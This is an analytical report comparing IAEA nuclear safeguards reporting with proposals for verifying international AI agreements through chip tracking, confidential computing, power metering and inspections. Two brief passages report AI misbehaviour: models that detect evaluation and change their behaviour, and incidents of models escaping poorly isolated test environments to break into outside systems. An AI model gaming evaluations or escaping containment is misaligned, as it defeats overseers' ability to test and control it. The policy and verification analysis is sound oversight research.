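When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the IAEA had given them neither an assurance nor proof of a weapon. Two days later Grossi told reporters that the agency saw no "structured programme to manufacture nuclear weapons". According to Anews' *IAEA chief sees no evidence of 'structured' Iran nuclear weapons plan* (2026), he added that the agency couldn't verify whether Iran had diverted material and that governments might have intelligence they hadn't shared. The three statements were compatible, and a government could accept them all without changing its view of Iran's programme.

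American officials gave several reasons for the war. In a video quoted in CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*, Trump accused Iran of trying to rebuild its nuclear program and of developing missiles that could soon reach America. Officials told The National (2026) and other news outlets that Iran had refused to discuss its missiles and that Trump wouldn't wait for Iran to hit American forces first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then have retaliated against American troops.

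Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) collects these explanations and argues that the nuclear program wasn't the main reason for the attack. The association opposed the war, but its evidence on this point is good. One American official called conventional missiles the short-term threat and nuclear weapons Iran's ultimate ambition. Grossi also said on 2 March that the strikes hadn't hit any nuclear plants. (The next day satellite pictures showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* later reported that nuclear sites were among the targets of the war.)

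If missiles were the main worry, even a perfect safeguards report couldn't have addressed it. Netanyahu's demands before the war suggest that he wanted much more than a report. Davenport (2026) writes in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* that he wanted Iran to dismantle its enrichment program, ship its enriched uranium abroad and accept inspections without notice. He also wanted its missiles limited to a short range and an end to its support for armed groups. He asked for inspections, but he wanted Iran to lose the ability to build a bomb first.

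According to the Arms Control Association, Gabbard told Congress on 17 March that American intelligence agencies had high confidence that they knew where Iran's nuclear material was. The IAEA had told its members that it couldn't verify the uranium stock. If both were right, either the United States hadn't told the IAEA everything it knew, or inspectors couldn't confirm the information without going there.

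Grossi's statement about weapons resembled one the IAEA made before an earlier war. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The IAEA also disputed American officials' claim that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for enrichment. The United States invaded that month, and searches afterwards found no active weapons program. The IAEA had been right, but Dolzikova notes that Washington trusted it less because it had missed so much in Iraq before 1991.

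Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June 2026. Grossi said Iran's promise not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). So the countries that had gone to war over Iran's intentions were likely to need inspectors again to establish what those intentions were. But in November the IAEA was still proposing "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back into Iran's key nuclear plants, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

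### What the United States, Russia and China use instead

The IAEA's conclusions about the United States, Russia and China were never meant to reassure these countries about each other's weapons. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, for example, inspectors have checked plutonium that the United States no longer needed for weapons. Russia can't learn from their findings how many warheads the United States still has or what it's building elsewhere.

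The IAEA came close to a larger role between 1996 and 2002, when it worked with the United States and Russia on a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing the weapons' design. An instrument would measure a closed container and compare the result with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A barrier would hide the measurements from the inspectors, who would see only a green or red light. The technical work went fairly well, but the two governments never put an agreement into force.

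Washington and Moscow preferred to check each other's deployed weapons directly. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, they exchanged detailed data twice a year on their long-range missiles and bombers and notified each other when these moved. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host covered to hide their shape. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections.

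This was almost the reverse of IAEA reporting. The rival got the detailed data, while the public mostly got totals. Each country could compare the figures with its own satellite pictures. It could also judge for itself how good the inspections were, as Argentina and Brazil can.

Very little of this was left in 2026:

| Source of information | Between | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New START inspections | United States and Russia | None since March 2020 |
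| New START data exchanges | United States and Russia | Stopped in 2023, when Russia suspended its participation |
| New START itself | United States and Russia | Expired in February 2026 with no replacement in force |
| Observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty | United States, Russia and others | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| 1988 agreement on notice of missile launches | United States and Russia | Separate from New START, so it didn't expire with it |
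| 2009 agreement on notice of missile launches | Russia and China | Extended in 2020 for ten years |

China has never joined a treaty like New START, and the United States has had to rely mostly on its own intelligence about Chinese weapons. The Pentagon estimates that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and will have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also stopped publishing the size of its civil plutonium stock, and its last figure was for the end of 2016.

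Satellites have become more important as the agreements have lapsed. In 2021 American researchers outside government found around 120 missile silos under construction near the Chinese city of Yumen in commercial satellite pictures. But the pictures couldn't show how many of the silos would hold missiles or how many warheads each missile would carry. New START inspectors could check the warhead count on the Russian missiles they chose. A satellite can't see under a missile's nose cone, so a cautious planner in Washington now has to assume more warheads than an inspector might have found.

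### What the cases can't show

As far as outsiders can tell, none of these rivals changed its policy mainly because of what the IAEA concluded. They usually had other sources of information, and they often worried most about things the IAEA wasn't checking. Trump objected to the terms of the Iran deal, and American and Russian planners wanted to know about each other's warheads. When a report did make a visible difference, it was often because a rival used it to argue its case to other governments, as North Korea did with the South Korean experiments and Israel did with the Board's finding against Iran.

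But most of these cases are famous because they went badly. A government that reads a clean report, decides its neighbour is probably honest and drops a study of its own bomb has no reason to announce it, and the study may have been secret anyway. Suppose safeguards had settled thirty such suspicions over fifty years and failed to settle five. The five failures would have produced speeches, resolutions and perhaps a war, so a historian would find all five and hardly any of the successes. The historian would find much the same record if safeguards had never settled a single suspicion.

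The small number of nuclear-armed states doesn't prove that safeguards have reassured rivals either. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 of them by the 1970s, and today there are nine. Safeguards probably deserve some of the credit, but so do American alliances, the cost of a weapons program and the fact that many countries never wanted one. Intelligence estimates written just before and after an inspection would be better evidence, because they could show whether officials became less suspicious and why, but governments seldom release them. Even these estimates could only show that officials had been reassured, not that they were right to be, and those who were reassured about Iraq before 1991 were wrong.

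## Proposals for a body that certifies AI programs

A government worried about a rival's AI program has no equivalent of the IAEA's conclusions to consult. Several groups of researchers have proposed how inspectors might produce them. One option is a third-party certifier that would keep its data confidential, as the IAEA does. Rivals could also inspect each other directly, as the United States and Russia did with missiles. The researchers have written mostly about how to detect violations and much less about who would read the findings.

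### Why the proposals start with chips

A large AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on a lot of data. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them closely. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Inspectors would struggle to find a stolen file, but a building full of chips is easier to find because it is large and expensive and uses a lot of electricity.

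*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) looks at how states could enforce rules on this kind of training. For example, a developer might need an independent safety auditor's approval before starting a risky training run. Mechanisms built into the chips would help show whether the developer had complied, and inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the mechanisms were there and nobody had tampered with them.

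Companies would worry that the visits could expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs. Baker thinks this fear would become manageable if engineers first found ways to check a chip without revealing what it was computing. States have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all disclose where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections.

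Baker also takes encouragement from the strongest nuclear inspection systems, which have had no known major failures, although undetected cheating would leave the same record. Baker also points out that nuclear safeguards began with research reactors and only later covered every plant in a country. An inspection system for AI could likewise start small, as long as governments could close its gaps quickly once they wanted to.

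### What inspectors could look at

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect a forbidden data centre or training run. Five don't need the suspected country's permission: satellite images, whistleblowers, electricity use, customs records and financial records. A rival that uses these methods itself has the raw evidence and doesn't need to trust a certifier. But a country could hide a data centre underground, build it inside a power plant, or buy the chips through shell companies.

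Three other methods would send inspectors to data centres, chip factories and the offices of AI developers. At a developer's office, they could interview staff, audit documents and records of training runs, and perhaps review code. That is much more intrusive than counting chips, because the code and records are trade secrets. The last two methods rely on special chips that would report their own location or any forbidden use.

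The inspectors could come from another country or from an international body. Wasil and colleagues leave the design of such a body to later work. Their list of open questions covers the body's powers, how it would make decisions, how nations would share control of it, and how it would handle violations, but not who would read an inspector's report.

### Checking a model without seeing it

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give far more attention to confidentiality in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American think tank RAND that hasn't yet had formal peer review. They started from a framework that the IAEA uses and kept its distinction between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Under their scheme, companies and governments would declare their groups of thousands of high-end AI chips and what they used them for. The rules would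 cover work that kept that many chips busy for months.

An inspector would then have to establish four things:

1. The declared work took place as declared.
2. The work followed the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
4. The country has no large groups of chips that it didn't declare.

A cheat will pick whichever of these is easiest to get around, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of violations of the first three kinds but only 30% of hidden data centres. A rival should assume a detection rate of about 30%. With the earlier example's assumptions, a clean report would lower the rival's suspicion from 10% to about 7.6%, compared with 1.2% if all four rates were 90%.

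The declarations would include model weights, training data and code, and hardly any company would hand these to a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues therefore want machines to do the checking. One option is a small group of computers that both sides have examined and can guard. A lot of information could enter it, but only a little could leave, such as whether the model complied. Another is Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips, which would work roughly like this:

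1. The developer supplies its model and the inspector supplies the tests, both encrypted.
2. Both sides read and approve the program that will run the tests.
3. The chip gives only that program access to the model and the tests.
4. The chip signs the result digitally, which shows that it came from the approved program.

If a rule banned the release of models that give real help with biological weapons, for example, the check might reveal only that a model had passed. The instrument for checking plutonium from dismantled weapons, with its green and red lights, relied on the same idea. The inspector would never see the weights, so she would have much less to keep confidential than an IAEA inspector does.

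The tests also need protection, because a developer that can read the questions in advance can prepare its model to pass them. But if the tests are kept secret, the developer has to worry that they will extract its own secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to something like "pass" or "fail", and letting the tests run the model but not read individual weights. These limits would protect the developer, but they would also give an inspector little information for investigating an odd result. Human testers could ask follow-up questions, but at a greater risk to confidentiality.

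Even a secure machine could pass a model that should fail. Recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026).

Some of this technology already exists. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tried out confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could hack today's versions of Confidential Computing. They therefore propose six largely separate ways to check compliance, which they call layers:

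| Layer | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and companies may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters, for example, show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | It probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
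| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations privately | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Third parties can't easily check the evidence |

They assessed the methods behind these layers for confidentiality, effectiveness, false alarms, security, cost and speed of setup. Each complete layer could in principle verify compliance on its own. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start soonest, since they need no new technology. Until researchers make much more progress, a determined state could probably still get around the three technical layers.

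Baker and colleagues deliberately don't cover which organisation should do the checking, so they also leave open who would receive the result. If the machines worked, a rival could get the "pass" directly, and no certifier would be needed to keep the model secret. But the rival would still have to rely on whoever wrote the tests and whoever searched for hidden data centres. The paper also lists what an inspector could do about ambiguous evidence, from asking for an explanation to demanding that a data centre pause its work, but the list doesn't cover whether other governments would hear about the suspicion in the meantime.

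### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes certifying countries rather than companies or individual AI projects. Each country would regulate its own AI developers according to an international standard, and a new International AI Organization would certify the countries that did this properly. Other countries could refuse to import goods that uncertified countries made with the help of AI, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips.

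The organisation would mainly inspect laws and regulators, so its staff might never need access to a model's weights. Companies would disclose confidential information to their own government, as most already do with tax records. At least the list of certified countries would have to be public, because customs officers couldn't enforce the import rules without it.

The organisation could publish much more than that. The plan is partly modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and publishes detailed assessments of individual countries. A similar report on an AI regulator could cover how many inspectors it employs, how often they visit developers, and whether it has ever penalised anyone. This would help a foreign government judge how far to trust the certificate, without revealing how a company trains its models.

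The plan would be less useful to a government worried about a rival's army, because it covers only civilian AI. It also relies on the national regulator being honest. A certificate could show that a regulator was competent, but a government that wanted to cheat could tell its regulator to ignore violations.

France has backed a weaker form of the trade condition. In November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security should be a condition for access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders had signed the call. Signing a set of principles is much easier than passing an inspection, so a rival would learn very little from market access granted on those terms.

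### Plans to stop the largest training runs

Other proposals would prevent the most powerful models from being trained, at least for a while. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" based partly on the NPT, the IAEA, the chemical weapons ban and an international arrangement on export controls. Authorities would record who owned advanced chips, check who was buying them, and limit production. The chips might also be designed to stop working after a fixed amount of computing or without a valid licence.

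Proposals for regulation often include two thresholds: a training run of 10²⁵ calculations, and a group of chips that can do 10²⁰ calculations per second. Running at full speed, such a group would reach the training limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. In practice, chips run well below full speed during training, but reaching the limit would still take only days. An inspector who read the logs once a month could easily arrive after the limit had been passed, which is a good argument for building the limits into the chips.

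Audits and reviews of computing logs would come afterwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this with tax enforcement, in which an employer withholds some tax in advance and an auditor later looks for fraud. Their framework doesn't assign the audits to a particular body or set out who could read the logs. The tax comparison doesn't settle who should have access either, because a tax office sees people's returns but their neighbours don't, and a foreign government might be in either position.

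Many of the mechanisms come from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues there published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban some AI research. The parties would also track AI chips and check how they were used. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

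The draft's rules on chips and training would be much easier to check without exposing secrets than its ban on research. A rival could learn how many chips a data centre holds, and that none of them was training a forbidden model, without learning much of commercial value. Checking the research ban would require somebody to know what individual scientists were working on. A government might share chip counts directly with its rival but insist that a discreet third party check the research.

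### What governments and companies have agreed so far

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator who works inside a company can learn things an outside tester would miss, such as whether staff are ignoring a warning. But these are promises by two American companies about their own programs, and nothing obliges either company to share the evaluators' findings with other countries, such as China.

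On 29 September President Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. An auditor could make a company more careful and reassure its board, but foreign governments have no role in the arrangement and no right to the auditor's conclusions.

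The talks between the United States and China involve a foreign government but no inspectors. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

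Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If the meeting counts as the exchange due by November, the exchange took place on time, but press accounts don't describe a separate session of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

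The following day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That would be a significant promise, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very hard, since an inspector would have to know how an army makes decisions in wartime.

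None of these arrangements gives a foreign government a finding that an independent inspector has verified. The incident channel comes closest to giving it any information, but that would be the other side's own account. That account could still be very useful. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese network, a quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. Silence would be much harder to interpret, because China couldn't tell whether nothing had happened, the Americans hadn't noticed, or they had decided not to call.

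Washington relies mostly on keeping chips away from China. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Baker and colleagues had suggested that a reliable way to verify how buyers use exported chips could replace such sweeping bans. American companies could then sell more chips, and China would have a commercial reason to allow the checks.

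### New calls for an international agency

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. The call followed several incidents in which AI models escaped from poorly isolated test environments and broke into outside systems. The body would set standards for containing such models and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The scientists also wanted developers to keep their most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

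The registry is the part of the proposal that bears on confidentiality. According to Report, the scientists want it to become public "eventually", which suggests that it would start out confidential. A delay would give companies time to fix a weakness before hackers read about it, and might make them more willing to report incidents. Report's account of the letter doesn't specify how long the delay would last or whether governments would see the entries before the public did. Early access would probably matter more to a rival government than publication.

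UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader appeal on 23 November at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). In remarks to reporters quoted by dpa-AFX, he asked countries only to begin discussions on a framework. That is a much smaller request and probably closer to what governments could manage in a year.

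Guterres also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The reported remarks don't cover what an evaluator would keep secret or whether countries would receive full results or just a conclusion. Countries could learn from a near miss without knowing which company was responsible, so an incident registry could leave out names, much as the IAEA does when it reports access problems. But a government trying to judge a particular rival would then learn very little from the registry.

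Such a body would face a lot of resistance. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI equivalent of the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said the bloc's AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI.

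Trump's position is less clear. He said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out an international inspectorate. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework.

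## What carries over from nuclear reporting to AI

An AI certifier could easily copy the IAEA's standard sentence about a country, but would struggle to reproduce the weighing, counting and sampling that make it credible. Some parts would be much harder to reproduce than others.

### Finding something to count

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a sample from a workbench can show that someone handled it there months ago. In April 2026 Rost argued that AI capabilities "have no equivalent". A test can prove that a model is able to plan a cyberattack, but if the model fails, a better test might still have revealed the ability. An inspector can also count centrifuges without knowing how to design one, whereas a tester may miss a skill that she doesn't have herself. Rost thinks that an "IAEA for AI" that doesn't solve this problem would copy the institution without the evidence that made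 it credible.

He's right about capabilities, but a certifier could count what goes into a model instead. Similarly, the IAEA measures the material a country would need to build a bomb, rather than whether its engineers are good enough to build one.

Chips are the closest AI equivalent to plutonium because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million. Nuclear accountants would call the remaining chips "material unaccounted for". A million chips would be enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 each, although nothing suggests that they all have the same owner.

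The same chip can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model, and it looks the same in both cases. A certifier would therefore have to account for computing time as well as chips. Inspectors who doubt the weight of a can of plutonium can weigh it again, but they can't check how a chip was used last March unless something recorded it at the time.

An electricity meter is an obvious recorder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter might miss, using measurements of an older Nvidia chip, the A100. They expressed the answer as a fraction:

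**β = largest hidden computation the meter can't exclude ÷ declared capacity of the machine**

With the meter alone, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so the meter couldn't exclude hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. That upper limit is deliberately cautious, but a schedule designed to cheat still hid at least 0.41 of that capacity. The meter does badly because the same calculation can use different amounts of energy. When inspectors had additional checks, such as rerunning the declared work under known conditions, β fell to 0.059 at best.

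At a site with 100,000 chips, six per cent equals about 6,000 chips working all year, so a meter could miss the kind of project it is meant to detect.

Governments care most about training runs, but they disagree about how large a run has to be to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that would ban runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, as if nuclear experts disagreed about whether a bomb took 8 kilograms of plutonium or 8 tonnes.

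The limit would also have to fall as developers learned to do more with less computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says some can already stay under it by training an existing model further or by teaching a small model to imitate a large one. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can work forever. They would use verification to keep track of the newest models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before everyone can build such models. This aim is more modest than the IAEA's but more realistic for AI.

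### Whether every large run is on the books

Before stating that no undeclared large training run took place, a certifier would need a full list of data centres and an account of what their chips did all year. It would also have to track each new chip from the factory and search for unlisted data centres. A cheater could split a forbidden run between a declared site and a hidden one, so Baker and colleagues suggest giving each check a limit below the overall one, such as half of it.

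Finding hidden sites is the hardest part. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program for sorting satellite pictures that recognised every data centre above this size in its sample and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the sample. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think the existence of sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips couldn't be ruled out.

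How much that matters depends on the limit. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and the table assumes that training achieves 40% of that rate.

| Size of training run | Time at a hidden site with 10,000 chips | Time with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 4 weeks | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 9 to 10 months | 4 weeks |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 9 to 10 months |

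If the limit were 10²⁷, a certifier that had ruled out hidden sites approaching 100,000 chips could be fairly confident that nobody had secretly broken it that year. It couldn't be as confident with a limit of 10²⁵, because a site small enough to escape notice could finish a run of that size in a month. An honest certifier would therefore include a number, as in "no indication of a hidden site with more than 50,000 chips", which the IAEA does not do in its statement about undeclared material.

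A cheat may not need one large site. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Parameters are roughly the same as weights, and the largest models have many more than 10 billion. Searching for suspicious buildings wouldn't help much against training spread out this way. Tracking chips from the factory would help more, since it works however widely the owner spreads them. If the tracking worked, the certifier would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began.

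### Which methods are ready

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to use. The table combines these ratings with Baker and colleagues' assessment from 2025.

| Method | What it could help show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Declared chips are where they should be | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented chips, how many and for how long | Usable now, but only for rented chips |
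| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Usable now, with unknown success rates |
| Software that recognises training from power and network use | A site is training a model | 95% accurate with cooperative operators, less reliable against disguise |
| Checks on where a chip is | Chips haven't moved to a secret site | Software versions soon, tamper-resistant hardware later |
| Running parts of the training again | Declared training really happened | Needs research |
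| Devices that record traffic between chips | Declared chips did no other large job | Needs research, and the best versions need new hardware |
| Counters built into chips | Total number of calculations | No working prototype |

The methods most useful for a treaty are mostly among the least developed. Ansari quotes an estimate that developing measuring features inside chips would take 18 months to four years, and that installing the new chips in enough data centres would take another four. A government that ordered such chips today might therefore wait until the early 2030s for enough of them to be in place.

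More money might shorten the wait. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one family of verification devices in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for a wider group in 2025. The combined total is roughly what the IAEA needed for one year of checking compliance with the Iran nuclear deal.

Whistleblowers could cover some of the gap, because large models take a lot of people to build. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to the first Gemini. Under one plan, employees could privately read parts of their company's declaration and meet inspectors regularly. An engineer who had worked on an undeclared training run would notice that it was missing. But a government could respond by using a small, carefully watched team, and that will get easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

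Research on declared sites is moving faster than research on hidden ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a way to gather evidence that a declared group of chips did no undeclared work, but it does not address undeclared groups.

### Secrets that fit on a disk

An AI company has more to lose from one dishonest inspector than the operator of a fuel plant does. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, while stealing a plutonium store's ledger does not give the thief any plutonium. A stolen training method could also save a rival months of work. Lists of sites and chips are less sensitive, although a rival could use them to choose targets, as Iran accused Israel of doing with the IAEA's information.

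*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the idea of a pass-or-fail machine to a block of training:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model and records a "hash" of each one, a short code that changes if the copy does but doesn't reveal its contents.
2. A sealed area of a chip, which outsiders can't look into, loads the saved copy for that block and checks its hash against the record.
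3. It repeats the calculations and compares the results with the recorded ones, allowing for small rounding differences.
4. It gives out one word, "pass" or "fail".

An inspector could check blocks at random, much as IAEA inspectors test cans. A pass would show that the declared training took place, but it would not rule out undeclared activity. Baker and colleagues also warn that a cheating developer might be able to forge records that pass a rerun, so researchers need to develop more tests.

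Zero-knowledge proofs could go further. They let someone check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the data, so in theory neither side would have to trust a sealed chip. But the proofs were extremely slow when Baker and colleagues compared speeds in early 2025. Proving one step of a model's answer took 803 seconds on a chip that could normally run 668 such steps per second, which is around 500,000 times slower. At that rate, proving one second of ordinary work would take about six days. The systems they looked at also failed to hide the model's design, which companies particularly want to protect.

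Newer methods are faster but prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a faster way to detect that a company has run a substantially different model from the one it promised. The method checks the use of a finished model, not its training, and a rival might also worry about smaller changes to the model. A November review, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), lists seven problems that remain to be solved before such proofs are practical.

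Sealed chips are much closer to use, but their security record is poor. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 55 weaknesses that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Either China would also have to trust a chip designed by an American company, or the United States would have to trust one designed by a Chinese company.

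An IAEA seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't stop them. Ansari thinks AI hardware should meet the same standard, since a government with enough time could break into any chip. Inspectors could also attach their own simple devices to the outside of the machines, after both sides have had a chance to take the devices apart and examine them.

Baker and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might eventually ask follow-up questions that a fixed test can't include. An AI inspector could read everything and then have its memory wiped, which isn't possible with a human inspector. Both countries would first have to agree on an AI that neither suspected of working for the other.

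### A report once a year

The IAEA's annual report comes out in late April, so a fact that inspectors recorded in January of the previous year is nearly 16 months old when governments read it. This delay is usually fine for a store of sealed plutonium cans.

AI changes much faster. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the systems can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time for this task length at roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time. If task length doubles every four months, it grows sixteenfold in 16 months, so a model that could do one-hour tasks at the time of the inspection might have a successor that could do tasks of two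 working days by the time of the report.

The exact rate is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about seventeenfold growth in a year, but about seven months over the whole period since 2019, or a little over threefold growth in a year. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent results by up to 20%, and it calls results above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long. The ability to complete longer tasks also doesn't translate directly into danger. But even at the slowest of these rates, last year's test results would be a poor guide to this year's models.

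A certifier could answer this objection fairly easily, because it need not report everything once a year. The number of data centres changes slowly, so quarterly figures would be enough. Test results could carry a date and the model's version, and expire when the developer changes the model. Baker and colleagues mention testing a model each time its training has used a set amount of computing, so a company that trained twice as fast would be inspected twice as often. In an emergency, the certifier could report the same day, as the IAEA's Director General can by writing to the Board.

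Frequent reports reveal some confidential information. If a certifier confirms a new test every time a company finishes a stage of training, rivals can work out how fast the company's training is progressing. The certifier could delay routine notices by a few weeks and send only warnings immediately.

### Starting with the great powers

The IAEA inspects Japan's whole civil nuclear industry but only what the United States and China choose to offer. An AI certifier couldn't start the same way. If it gave 150 countries a clean report but left out the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, neither government would get the information it wanted.

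The United States and China would both have strong reasons to refuse inspections of their AI programs. Non-nuclear states accepted inspectors partly because they needed other countries' fuel and reactors. The United States already has the best chips, so nobody can offer it the same deal. It would have to want information about China badly enough to give up information about itself. If the certifier caught either country cheating and referred the case to the Security Council, as happens with nuclear violations, that country would veto any action.

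The missile treaties show that great powers sometimes accept inspection when they get the same rights in return. They also suggest that each would want its own people to take part in inspections, as Argentina and Brazil have at ABACC. Two governments with large intelligence services might be reluctant to accept a body that reported only its conclusions. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national inspection office hires citizens of other countries to interview staff. The inspected country might worry less about spies, while the office could still use its own government's intelligence.

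Other countries might get some benefit without inspecting anything themselves. Baker and colleagues argue that these countries could rely on the United States and China to catch each other's violations, since each has a reason to look. This works less well if the two have agreed to ignore something, such as military uses of AI. Smaller countries would then want a certifier that answered to them too.

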